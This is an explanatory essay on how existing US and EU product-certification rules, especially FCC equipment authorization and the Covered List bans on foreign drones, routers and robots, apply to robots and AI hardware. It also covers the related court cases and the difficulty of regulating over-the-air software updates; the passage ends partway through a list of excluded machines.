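# Governing robots and AI hardware through existing device certification

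## How devices are approved for sale

Product certification is the set of procedures by which makers show that their devices meet legal requirements. Governments developed it to address hazards such as electric shock, radio interference and bad brakes, long before companies sold machines that run neural networks. It now applies to robots, cars, medical devices and computing hardware that run artificial intelligence (AI), because they are also products. Much of the policy interest is in embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or car. The US has no comprehensive federal law in force on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so the older product rules make up much of the federal law that matters to a robot maker.

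Lawyers call the approval procedure conformity assessment. Its forms differ mainly in who must approve the device before it can be sold: the maker alone, a private certifier, or a public authority.

### Three routes to market

Self-declaration is the least demanding route. The maker tests the product, keeps the results on file and states that the product complies. Most devices that emit radio energy need authorization from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before import or sale, and the FCC's version of self-declaration is called Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. The eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, the online text of the FCC's rules, requires that a company in the United States take responsibility for the product, but the company sends the agency a sample or test data only if asked. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, the company does not need to use an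 accredited laboratory. No outsider examines the evidence before sale, so testing is the only delay.

European law uses the same route for many products. The maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. On a self-declared product, the mark is the maker's own claim to have met the European rules that apply, though buyers easily mistake it for an award.

Devices that lawmakers consider riskier need a private certifier's approval before they can be sold. The FCC describes certification as its most rigorous process, for the radio devices most likely to cause harmful interference. An accredited laboratory tests the device, then a Telecommunication Certification Body, a private organisation that the FCC recognises, reviews the file for a fee. The applicant may not sell the device until the grant appears on the FCC's website. The file contains the user instructions,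 a description of the circuits, a block diagram, photographs and a report of radio measurements. The certifier must also find that a grant would serve the public interest. That standard is broad, but nearly all the documents the certifier reviews concern radio.

The European counterpart is the notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to check certain products before sale. In one common procedure, EU-type examination, the notified body examines a product's technical design and development. *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, Springlex's reproduction of part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, describes this procedure. In both systems, the certifier's review takes time on top of testing. For categories on the FCC's pre-approval guidance list, the certifier must also consult the agency, which may test a sample itself and must agree before the certifier grants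 certification.

Approval by a public authority puts the heaviest burden on the applicant. European authorities approve car models, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves the riskiest medical devices. Officials examine the design and test evidence, along with clinical data for some medical devices. This commonly takes months, or years for a new airliner. Unlike a self-declared product, which stays on sale if the agency does nothing, a product that needs public approval stays off the market until the agency approves it.

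### Standards and accreditation

Statutes rarely contain numbers that an engineer can test against. European product laws set broad "essential requirements", and technical standards specify the forces, temperatures and test methods. A maker who follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard with legal effect, is presumed to have met the law. Makers may prove compliance in other ways, but they then have to show for themselves how the product meets the requirements. American regulators often write a standard directly into their rules, as the FCC has done with industry methods for measuring radio emissions.

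European standards take an average of six years to write, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four, which is still long compared with the life of a robot's control software. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" where the standards bodies fail to deliver. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, described a political deal of June 2026 on this power. Under the deal, the Commission may use the power without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months.

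An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory or certifier is competent, usually against international standards for such organisations. In Europe, accreditation is a public rather than commercial task. It gives good reason to trust that a laboratory measured radio power correctly, but it does not show that radio power was the right thing to measure. Certifiers also still depend on fees from the companies whose products they judge. The FCC addresses this by keeping final authority. Certifiers cannot waive rules or take enforcement action, and the agency can review everything they do.

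### Checks after sale

Because the system relies heavily on makers' own claims, someone needs to test products that are already on sale, which is called market surveillance. Officials take goods from shops, websites and ports, ask for the technical file and send samples to a laboratory. If a product is dangerous, they can order it off the market or have the maker recall it, which means getting units back from buyers or repairing them. The FCC gives part of this work to its private certifiers, who must retest samples of the products they have certified and report failures.

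European authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, Ashton reports, up from 82 a year earlier. That comes to about 46,000 products across the EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports for compliance, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels grew faster than the number of inspectors. The European Commission calls the surveillance "insufficient". National authorities issued 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products in 2025. That spring they checked toys and small electronics on four large online marketplaces, and 55% failed to comply with the rules. Officials had picked those goods because they expected problems, so the rate is a poor guide to products in general. A large robot from a known company is also easier to find than a cheap toy in a parcel. But the value of a self-declaration depends on the chance that someone will check it, and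 for most goods that chance is small.

### A humanoid robot for the home

Suppose an American factory makes a 30 kg humanoid robot for household chores. It has Wi-Fi, a lithium battery and a learned control program, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The maker updates this program over the air. The example uses an American-made robot because foreign-produced humanoids joined the FCC's list of banned equipment in July 2026, as Miller (2026) reports in *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*.

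The Wi-Fi alone triggers the stricter FCC route because the FCC's *Report and Order* lists wireless local area networking equipment among the devices that need certification. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard official commentary, lists the laws on machinery, radio equipment and hazardous substances among the EU's product laws. The table gives the main rules.

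| Where | Rule | What it covers | Who checks before sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | FCC certification | The Wi-Fi transmitter: frequencies, power, stray emissions, human exposure to radio energy | Accredited laboratory and private certifier |
| US | FCC Supplier's Declaration of Conformity | Radio noise from the processors and other electronics | Maker |
| US | FCC Covered List | Whether the robot or a radio module in it is on the list of equipment judged a security risk | Applicant signs a statement; certifier reviews it |
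| US and EU | Lithium battery transport rules | Whether the battery withstands heat, vibration, shock and short circuit | Maker or its laboratory |
| EU | Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation is replacing | Crushing, falls, emergency stops, control failures | Usually the maker |
| EU | Radio Equipment Directive | Use of the radio spectrum, interference, electrical safety, some network security | Maker, or a notified body where harmonised standards leave gaps |
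| EU | Hazardous substances directive | Lead, cadmium and similar materials in the electronics | Maker |
| EU | Batteries Regulation | Substances in the battery, and its labelling | Maker, for most requirements |
| EU | General Product Safety Regulation | Risks to consumers that more specific laws leave out | Maker |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act, for products sold from 11 December 2027 | Security of the software and its updates against attack | Maker, or a notified body for some categories |

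The robot's movements around people fall mainly under two of the European rules, the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Regulation. No US federal agency approves the physical safety of a home robot before sale, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can pursue a dangerous one afterwards. The FCC's file contains one item on software, which applies to Wi-Fi in most of the 5 GHz range: a description of how the applicant prevents unauthorised changes to the radio settings. The applicant does not have to describe the software that makes the robot walk, grip or stop.

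As the European Commission warns, CE marks on the components do not guarantee that the finished product complies, and whoever assembles the robot is responsible for the compliance of the whole robot.

### Why software updates strain the system

Approval applies to a design at a point in time. An FCC certification covers units identical to the tested sample, apart from ordinary manufacturing variation and some permitted changes. A product sold in Europe must meet the law in force when the maker placed it on the market. This works well for a kettle, because the one in use is essentially the same as the one tested. A robot may get a new control program every month, so it may no longer behave as it did when it was tested.

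Suppose the maker sends out two updates, one that raises the Wi-Fi transmitter's maximum power beyond the approved level and one that lets the robot carry pans of boiling water. If the transmitter is a software-defined radio, the maker must give the FCC test results and wait for an acknowledgement before loading the first update. The second needs no filing because, under the eCFR text, software changes that do not affect radio emissions are exempt, and people other than the certificate holder may make them. This is sensible for an agency that manages radio interference, but it means the FCC's strictest procedure does not cover the update more likely to hurt someone.

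European law comes closer with the concept of substantial modification, a change so large that the product counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. The European Commission sets three conditions that must all hold: the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is of a new kind or the risk has risen; and someone makes the product available or, under some laws, puts it into service. Whoever makes the change takes on a manufacturer's duties, including the paperwork and the CE mark, but need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. The Commission's guide also has a three-point test for software, according to the law firm Cooley (2022), and the Commission expects makers to foresee the risks of built-in software when they first sell the product.

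The risk from boiling water probably meets the second condition. Whether the update meets the first depends on the maker's original risk assessment. If that assessment already covered hot liquids, the update stays out of the category, so a maker benefits from listing many possible changes in advance, provided it has really assessed them. The third condition suits a new batch of robots that leaves the factory with the new program better than a robot already in someone's kitchen, because European product legislation largely stops applying once a product reaches its user, leaving surveillance and recall. The allowance for skipping tests on unaffected aspects also assumes that someone can tell which aspects are unaffected, which may be difficult when retraining a neural network to carry pans may also change how the robot climbs stairs.

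The Cyber Resilience Act has a somewhat wider test for substantial modification. Under its recital 39, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, an update counts if it changes the product's purpose in an unforeseen way or increases cybersecurity risk, and the maker then makes the updated version available on the market. Security fixes that lower the risk and leave the purpose unchanged do not count. A robot sold before 11 December 2027 is normally outside the Act's main requirements, but a substantial modification after that date brings it under them, as the industry group OSADL (2026) explains. These rules deal with protection against attackers, so a robot that meets them may still be clumsy.

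There is no easy solution. Requiring approval for every update would make owners wait for fixes to known dangers, but if no updates needed approval, the robot would soon differ from the one that was certified.

### Two views of existing product law

Some people conclude that governments should start with the laws they have. A duty to sell safe machines applies whether the danger comes from a loose bolt or a neural network, and the authorities that enforce it already have inspectors, penalties and powers at the border, which a new AI regulator would need years to acquire. The FCC's list of banned equipment shows how powerful an existing procedure can be, and Congress did not have to pass a robot law first. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorization, so a refusal effectively keeps a product out of the country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Foreign-Produced Technology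 in the Crosshairs* (2026).

Others answer that inspectors examine the wrong things. A border officer can stop a robot that lacks an FCC authorization, but the authorization contains no evidence about how the robot behaves near a toddler. Standards come late, tests cover a fixed sample, and a learned program can fail in situations that nobody thought to test. Many of the most capable AI systems are also online services, so there may be no device to inspect. On this view, AI needs its own law, with duties covering a model's training, release and updates. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly does this, although it relies on existing product checks for much of the AI inside regulated goods.

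The disagreement is sharpest over software that never enters a regulated device, where product law has little to offer. For a robot in a kitchen it is narrower. Existing law plainly reaches the machine, and what remains open is whether anyone with the power to refuse or recall it also has evidence about its behaviour. That varies a good deal from one regime to another, so the same five questions apply to each case:

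1. What triggers the rule? It may be a radio transmitter, a moving part, a medical purpose or a place of manufacture, and a product without the trigger escapes.
2. Can the rule address the AI's behaviour, or only the hardware around it?
3. Who checks: the maker, a private certifier or a public authority?
4. What can the authorities do after sale, including after an update?
5. Does the rule serve safety, which is protection from accidental harm, or security, which is protection from deliberate acts by an adversary?

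One approval procedure can serve more than one aim. FCC authorization began as a way to prevent interference, and the Covered List has since made it a national security tool as well. The list first targeted particular suppliers, and *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes its expansion to entire categories of foreign-produced technology. A robot that passes this security check can still be physically unsafe, for example if it is prone to falling on people.

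## The FCC's list of banned equipment, from Huawei to drones and routers

Congress gave the FCC power over devices so that it could prevent radio interference. Section 302 of the Communications Act lets the agency make reasonable rules on the "interference potential" of devices that emit radio energy. The same section makes it illegal to manufacture, import, sell or ship a device that breaks those rules. The prohibition therefore covers any device that lacks a required FCC authorization, whatever the agency's reason for refusing it.

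Until 2022 the national security risk of a company's equipment was not such a reason. The change took four years and three acts of Congress. Judge Pan (2024), in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the leading court decision on the subject, recounts most of the sequence:

1. In a defense law of 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from named Chinese companies. They included the network suppliers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.
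2. In March 2020 Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, or Secure Networks Act. It told the FCC to publish a list of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. This became the Covered List. Nobody could spend FCC subsidies on listed equipment, but a buyer using private money still could buy it.
3. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to stop authorizing listed equipment altogether. Some commenters doubted that any statute allowed this on security grounds.
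4. In November 2021 Congress answered them with the Secure Equipment Act. The Act cites the FCC's proposal by docket number, and it gave the agency a year to adopt rules under which it would "no longer review or approve" applications for listed equipment.
5. In November 2022 the FCC adopted the ban, which now stands in section 2.903 of its rules (47 CFR 2.903).

Being on the list originally meant losing a subsidy, but it came to mean that new models could not be sold in the United States. The criteria for listing stayed the same, even though Congress had written them for a spending rule.

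The agency disputes that any of this was a departure from past practice. The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed in a later case that Hikvision brought, points out that the opening sentence of the Communications Act of 1934 gives "the national defense" as one of the agency's purposes. It adds that the FCC has had a Defense Commissioner for more than 60 years and has long weighed security when foreign companies seek a stake in American networks. But that history mostly concerns networks and their owners, and the brief accepts that before the 2022 rule, companies could import and sell listed equipment as long as no federal subsidy paid for it.

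### How a determination becomes a ban

Under the Secure Networks Act, the FCC must rely on one of four sources, rather than its own judgment, to decide which equipment is dangerous: an executive branch interagency body with national security expertise, the Commerce Department acting under an executive order on technology supply chains, an "appropriate national security agency", or the definition of banned Chinese equipment in the 2018 defense law. The entries for drones and routers came from interagency bodies convened by the White House. These bodies set out their findings in National Security Determinations, which describe the threat and define the equipment.

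In its *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the Chinese drone maker DJI, the FCC argues that security agencies or Congress find the risk and that it must then list whatever they have identified. A staff office, the Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, publishes the notice. Once it does, section 2.903 blocks new authorizations, and section 302 blocks the import and sale of equipment without one.

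The FCC has usually updated its list one business day after the determination that equipment poses a threat, according to *Tip of the Spear*, an analysis by lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026). The FCC does not reopen that determination, and the agencies responsible can make it with little formal process. No step requires anyone to test a product. Laboratories and private certifiers still measure devices' radio emissions, but their results make no difference for listed equipment.

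Goel and colleagues give four reasons why the administration prefers the FCC's list to other tools, such as the Commerce Department's power to ban transactions. They say that FCC authorization is broad, the list can be updated quickly, entries can leave room for favoured products, and opponents have difficulty getting a court to review an entry. They call the result industrial policy driven by security concerns, and they write to advise affected companies, not to campaign against the list.

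The rule leaves room for favouritism mainly through Conditional Approval, an exemption that the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant for equipment in the newer categories. The executive branch therefore decides both what to ban and whom to exempt, although the FCC issues the ban. Lobbying for or against a particular company would be more effective at those departments than at the certifiers.

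### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC began listing whole types of product by place of manufacture in December 2025.

| Date | What the FCC listed | Main limits and exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | Telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, only equipment for public safety, government facilities, critical infrastructure and other national security uses |
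| 22 December 2025 | All foreign-produced drones and their critical components, plus communications and video equipment from DJI and its Chinese rival Autel | Some drones and components exempted in January 2026, including those on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of cleared models; toy drones removed in June 2026 |
| 23 March 2026 | All foreign-produced consumer routers | Routers solely for federal government use |
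| July 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robots | Exemptions available, as for drones and routers |

In the newer categories, models with an existing authorization may stay on sale unless the FCC takes a further step against them.

The drone entry began as an inquiry into two companies. In section 1709 of the defense law for 2025, Congress gave security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI or Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If they reached no decision, the companies' equipment would go on the list anyway. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 offering its products for inspection. DJI's *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says the company never got an answer and that, as far as it knows, no security agency has specifically investigated its products.

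On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, officials instead issued a determination about every drone made outside the United States. They wrote that foreign-produced drones and components could allow persistent surveillance, data theft and destructive operations over American territory. They also cited attacks on large gatherings, disruption of supply chains, and the health of the American drone industry. The FCC's bureau updated the list the next day. DJI complains that the determination neither mentioned the company nor analysed its drones. The FCC's motion shows that the determination did refer to the companies listed in section 1709 as an example of producers that a foreign government might be able to use, but that reference does not amount to an examination of their drones.

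A listing mainly affects future models, but for DJI the FCC also told certifiers to set aside authorizations granted in the previous 30 days. This affected 14 products, nine of which were not drones, because the part of the entry that names DJI covers its communications and video equipment generally. DJI expects to lose $700 million from those products in 2026, and another $860 million from 25 new models that it had planned to launch in the United States. These forecasts come from a litigant trying to show the court that the harm is serious, but even if the real losses are much lower, the ban would still be among the costliest things the authorization program has done to one company. American police departments, fire departments and energy companies that use DJI drones may keep flying the ones they own, but they cannot buy the new models.

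The FCC added the router entry on 23 March 2026, three days after an interagency body issued its determination. The entry covers networking devices meant mainly for homes that customers can install themselves. *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (Wallsten, 2026) quotes FCC guidance that treats a router as foreign-made if any major stage of production happens abroad, including design and development as well as assembly. Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found virtually no consumer routers made in the United States. The one widely cited exception was some models for SpaceX's Starlink internet service, which the company says it makes in Texas. American brands such as Netgear, Eero and Google manufacture abroad. Goel and colleagues report that the newer entries also use domestic-content thresholds from "Buy America" purchasing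 rules to decide what is foreign. They warn companies that a product can count as American under one such regime and foreign under another.

Goel and colleagues list cellular modules for connected devices, networked medical equipment and data center hardware as possible additions to the list. They also cite a Reuters report that officials are considering adding optical transceivers, the parts that carry data between machines over fibre. Adding transceivers would affect the data centers where companies train and run AI.

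The FCC has also begun to act against models that it approved before listing them. Under a procedure it adopted in October 2025, it can forbid further import and marketing of a previously authorized model, though not its use. In June 2026 it did so for equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. That notice (FCC, 2026) did not cover drones or routers, but in July and August the agency proposed similar limits for some drones. One of these proceedings concerns foreign "military-grade" drones. In an order of 28 August, *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS* (FCC, 2026), staff refused requests for more time to comment. The requests came from groups including a trade association of fuel and petrochemical makers and DRONERESPONDERS, a group for emergency services that fly drones, which suggests that the list now affects industries well outside telecommunications.

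### Is a drone communications equipment?

Congress wrote the Secure Networks Act with networks in mind. The list covers "communications equipment or services", which the Act defines as those essential to providing advanced communications service, roughly meaning broadband. A Huawei base station plainly fits that definition. A home router arguably does too, since it passes data between a household and the internet. A drone has a radio link to its controller, but neither drones nor security cameras are needed to provide broadband.

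The Act adds a test of function. As Pan summarises it, equipment belongs on the list only if it is capable of one of three things:

- routing or redirecting users' data, or making that data visible;
- letting someone disrupt a communications provider's network remotely;
- "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" to national security or the safety of Americans.

The data and disruption tests are real limits that an engineer could check. The last test excludes almost nothing, because a security agency's finding of unacceptable risk is enough to meet it. If courts read that test literally, the function test as a whole excludes nothing, and the definition of communications equipment is the main limit left.

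The newer entries are also harder to fit within the Act, which covers equipment "produced or provided by any entity" where a determination finds that equipment from "such entity" poses the risk. That wording fits a single company such as Huawei. To apply it to all foreign drones or routers, the FCC has to treat one finding as covering every producer outside the United States, including producers that the agencies never looked at. This is not the obvious reading, but a court might accept it, given how much latitude judges allow on security.

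### What the Hikvision rulings settle

After the FCC adopted its 2022 ban, Hikvision and Dahua argued in court that cameras are not communications equipment and so should never have been on the list. In April 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the claim without deciding whether it was right.

Pan reasoned that Congress knew in November 2021 that the Covered List included both companies. The list was public and named them, as did the FCC proposal cited in the Secure Equipment Act, and a committee memorandum on the bill mentioned their parent companies. By ordering the FCC to refuse authorization for equipment on the list, Congress had ratified its contents, so any earlier mistake by the FCC no longer mattered. The court added that if the statute were ambiguous, it would defer to the other branches on national security.

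The court said in a footnote that it held only that Congress had ratified the list as it stood when the Secure Equipment Act passed, and that it expressed no view on the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act. The FCC added drones and routers four years later. For DJI and Autel, it can point to section 1709, in which Congress named both companies and provided for their listing. Its legal basis is weaker for every other foreign drone, where it relies mainly on the wording of the Secure Networks Act, and for routers, which have no equivalent of section 1709.

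Hikvision and Dahua won on a different point. Their equipment was banned only for certain uses, including the surveillance of "critical infrastructure", which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. The sectors include food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The companies said the definition could cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC did not rebut them. At oral argument, its lawyer could not name any infrastructure that fell outside the definition. The court called the definition arbitrary, struck it down and sent it back to the agency, but left the ban in place.

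The victory had limited practical value. The FCC had frozen the companies' applications until it approved a plan to keep their products away from prohibited uses, and the ruling did not order it to start processing them. Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025) reported that almost eleven months later Hikvision was still asking the court for such an order, over the FCC's opposition. A regulator that controls entry to a market can therefore keep a product out by not acting on its application, even after losing part of a case.

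Hikvision's second case concerns the October 2025 procedure for products already on sale. According to Dreid (2026), in *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*, the company argues that Congress never gave the FCC power to pull authorized equipment from the market by listing it. According to the FCC's brief, Hikvision also makes the broader claim that only radio interference can justify an equipment authorization decision.

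The FCC's first main answer is that Hikvision sued too early. The procedure requires a public notice, at least 30 days for comment and a weighing of economic effects against security, so adopting it did not by itself take anything away from the company. The FCC's second answer is that Congress has settled the matter. The agency concedes in its brief that the Secure Equipment Act "is not phrased as an explicit grant of authority", but the Act required the FCC to refuse new authorizations on security grounds and left it free to write rules on revoking old ones in a separate proceeding. The FCC also argues that a power to grant approval normally includes a power to withdraw it for the same reasons.

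The FCC seems to have the stronger argument. Congress considered the question of older authorizations in 2021 and chose to postpone it, which makes little sense if it thought the agency could never act on them. At oral argument the judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*, and no decision had appeared by early December 2026. A win for the FCC would make every existing authorization less secure, since a later determination could end sales of a product that had passed every test when it was approved. Such a ruling would not settle whether a drone or a router belongs on the list.

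### DJI's attempt to reach a court

DJI challenged the listing in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in California, on 20 February 2026. It argued that the FCC had skipped required procedures, gone beyond what Congress authorized and denied the company due process under the Fifth Amendment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026). In its petition, DJI (2026) also accuses the FCC of using the listing to restrict imports of older products and of new ones that the entry does not cover.

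The FCC replied that the court could not yet hear the case. DJI had asked the agency in January to reconsider, and the listing is not a final order while that request is pending. The notice also came from bureau staff, and the Communications Act requires a company to seek review by the full Commission before going to court. Both rules are common in administrative law and let an agency correct its own mistakes before a court steps in.

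They work less well when a staff decision takes effect the day it is issued. DJI argues that the FCC could avoid judicial review permanently by never ruling on the request, because it has no deadline to act. The law firm Wiley makes the same point about bureau decisions in its *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, but notes that courts typically insist on a ruling from the full Commission first. DJI's lawyers also argue that the FCC's position would make the ban itself unlawful. The statutes require "the Commission" to place equipment on the list, so if an act of the bureau is not an act of the Commission, they say, the Commission has not listed anything. As a compromise, DJI asked the court to pause the case for six months rather than dismiss it, which the FCC opposed.

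DJI has already faced this delay. In June 2026, five months after the company asked for reconsideration, the agency opened another round of comments, to run until 28 August. According to the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026), the subject was a security assessment of two DJI drone systems by the firm OnDefend, which DJI had submitted. Whatever its quality, the assessment examined actual drones, and it entered the record half a year after the ban took effect.

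A separate case suggests how judges might react if they reach the evidence. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it believes support China's military, and it is barred from contracting with them. On 14 August 2026, in the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), DJI won a second hearing over its place on that list. According to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026), the lower court had relied only on the unclassified record, and the appeals court found no publicly stated reason in it for the view that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The ruling concerns a different statute and does not bind the FCC. It also does not clear DJI, because the classified record may contain the reason. But it shows that deference on national security does not always stop a court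 from examining the basis for a finding.

### Country of origin as a measure of risk

The litigation reflects a disagreement about what makes a device dangerous. The FCC's lists now use place of production as a proxy for security risk. Wallsten thinks it is a poor proxy, and his main evidence comes from the attacks the government cited to justify the router ban.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, broke into home and office routers and used them to hide attacks on American infrastructure. According to the Justice Department, most of the routers were models from Cisco and Netgear, both American companies. The routers were vulnerable because the companies had stopped sending security updates for them. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, got into American telephone carriers through Cisco equipment, and Cisco's researchers found that most of the intrusions they reviewed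 involved stolen passwords and similar credentials. Netgear manufactures abroad, so the new rule would cover its future models, but making the old ones in the United States would not have kept them updated.

Wallsten compares the router ban with the FCC's earlier handling of Huawei. Between 2019 and 2022 the agency took public comments, and he credits them with several improvements. The FCC banned new Huawei and ZTE equipment outright but let the camera and radio makers show that they could keep their products away from sensitive uses. Among handsets, it covered only those with connections of at least 200 kilobits per second, which left out simpler radios. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to help carriers replace equipment they had already bought. The commissioners approved the final order 4–0. For the 2026 router ban, the FCC took three days, published no cost-benefit analysis, and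 applied the same rule to routers from Finland and China.

He concedes that the Secure Networks Act may leave the FCC little choice about listing equipment once it receives a determination. But he objects that the FCC still had a choice about definitions, transition periods and guidance, and could have asked for comments on those.

The comparison is useful, though Wallsten goes too far when he calls it "a controlled experiment". Congress had already named Huawei before the FCC acted, which made a narrow rule much easier to write. Public comment also helped the earlier rules less in court than he suggests. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Hikvision because Congress had ratified the list, but it struck down the definition of critical infrastructure, which had come out of the rulemaking that Wallsten admires. Consultation probably does produce better rules, but the Huawei-era list gets more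 of its legal strength from an act of Congress than from public comment.

The case for the FCC starts with threats that can't be seen in past attacks, such as a manufacturer hiding something in hardware or sending a harmful update years after a device has passed inspection. The December determination stressed that some foreign governments can compel companies under their jurisdiction, and that a company might use its position as the producer to do harm. On this view, a clean laboratory report offers little reassurance, because the maker still controls the software after the test. This is a serious concern for any machine that learns or takes updates, and a drone with a camera, a motor and an internet connection gives an attacker more to exploit than a telephone does.

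According to the FCC's brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, also backed limits on equipment authorized before it was listed, as did the Heritage Foundation and the Hudson Institute. Their position follows from the FCC's own premise, because if a product is too dangerous to approve today, an approval from three years ago is no reason to keep importing it. Motorola Solutions also supported the limits and joined the Hikvision case on the FCC's side. It sells security cameras and two-way radios in competition with listed companies, so it stands to gain from their exclusion whether or not their products are dangerous.

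The argument about foreign governments, though, supports a narrower rule than the one in force. It justifies concern about companies that answer to a hostile state, but it gives little reason to ban a router that an American company designs and has assembled in Vietnam, and even less to ban one from Finland. Wallsten accepts that tampering during production is a real danger. He would restrict makers with documented ties to hostile intelligence services and impose supply chain and software maintenance duties on all others. He also notes that the router ban fits poorly with an emergency, because the federal government may still buy the routers and the millions already in American homes can remain in use. Some of those could become less safe, because the FCC's waiver allowing software updates for listed routers is guaranteed only until March 2027.

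The conditions for an exemption suggest a second aim of moving production to the United States. To get Conditional Approval, which lasts up to 18 months, a router maker must disclose its management and supply chain, present a schedule for moving production to the United States, and report its progress every quarter. A country may well have good reasons to want its own router and drone factories, including the fear of losing supplies in a war, and the drone determination says so openly. But a plan to open a factory is not evidence that the software is secure, and a company could meet the requirement while shipping the same code.

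The FCC may be moving toward regulating devices by their components. In October 2026 it barred two products because they contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). It has also proposed that makers disclose bills of materials, which list a product's software and hardware components, and that every device in a listed category go through certification, even if it is American-made. Goel and colleagues describe these ideas as part of an effort to turn a system built for radio testing into one for controlling supply chains. A certifier could use a software bill of materials to check where a drone's code came from and whether it includes a component with a known flaw. For a learned flight controller, the bill might list the model and its supplier but not describe how the drone flies.

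## The 2026 US ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. New models of most foreign-made mobile robots can no longer get the authorization they need for import or sale in the United States unless the Department of War exempts them. As with drones and routers, the listing implements a National Security Determination, which executive branch officials sent to the FCC the day before.

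The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the notice that made the change, reproduces the main findings. The officials wrote that foreign-made robots create a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security. They also found a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure "and thus the safety and security of U.S. persons". They feared that someone could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or control the robots remotely. They therefore considered safety only as a consequence of an attack, and did not describe accidents such as a robot falling on a child because of poor balance software.

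The entry covers many machines without legs as well as humanoid and four-legged robots, but it does not stop all imports. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), shops may still import and sell models that the agency authorized earlier, people may keep the robots they own, and federal agencies may still buy foreign ones. *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026) described a ban on importing humanoid and four-legged robots, which overstates the limits on imports and leaves out the other machines covered.

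### Which robots the entry covers

The law firm Steptoe sets out the definition in full. An advanced robotic device is a "mechanical mobile device" that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking or ground station.
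- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a component that can connect to a network, by wire or radio, at 200 kilobits per second or more in either direction.
- It has software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, movement, perception or data collection, or that lets someone command it remotely. This includes firmware and "AI or machine-learning model weights", the numbers that a neural network learns in training.

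Few modern robots fail these conditions. Ordinary Wi-Fi is far faster than 200 kilobits per second, and a heavy dock can push a light robot over the weight threshold. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the FCC's FAQ confirms that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the definition. The ban on new foreign vacuums seems deliberate, although Tom's Hardware reported that it may have been inadvertent. The determination relies partly on a security flaw in household robots, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) observes, so its drafters plainly had such products in mind.

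Warehouse vehicles caused more confusion. K&L Gates advised on 3 August that an automated guided vehicle, which typically carries goods along a set path, might fall outside the entry. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that the FCC updated its answers on 20 August to say that such vehicles may be covered even if they follow predefined paths. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the listing, also counts delivery robots, autonomous forklifts and robot arms on mobile bases as covered.

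The definition leaves out six groups of machines:

- connected vehicles of any weight, a category borrowed from a separate Commerce Department rule;
- vehicles that run only on rails;
- drones, which have their own entry;
- unmanned underwater vehicles;
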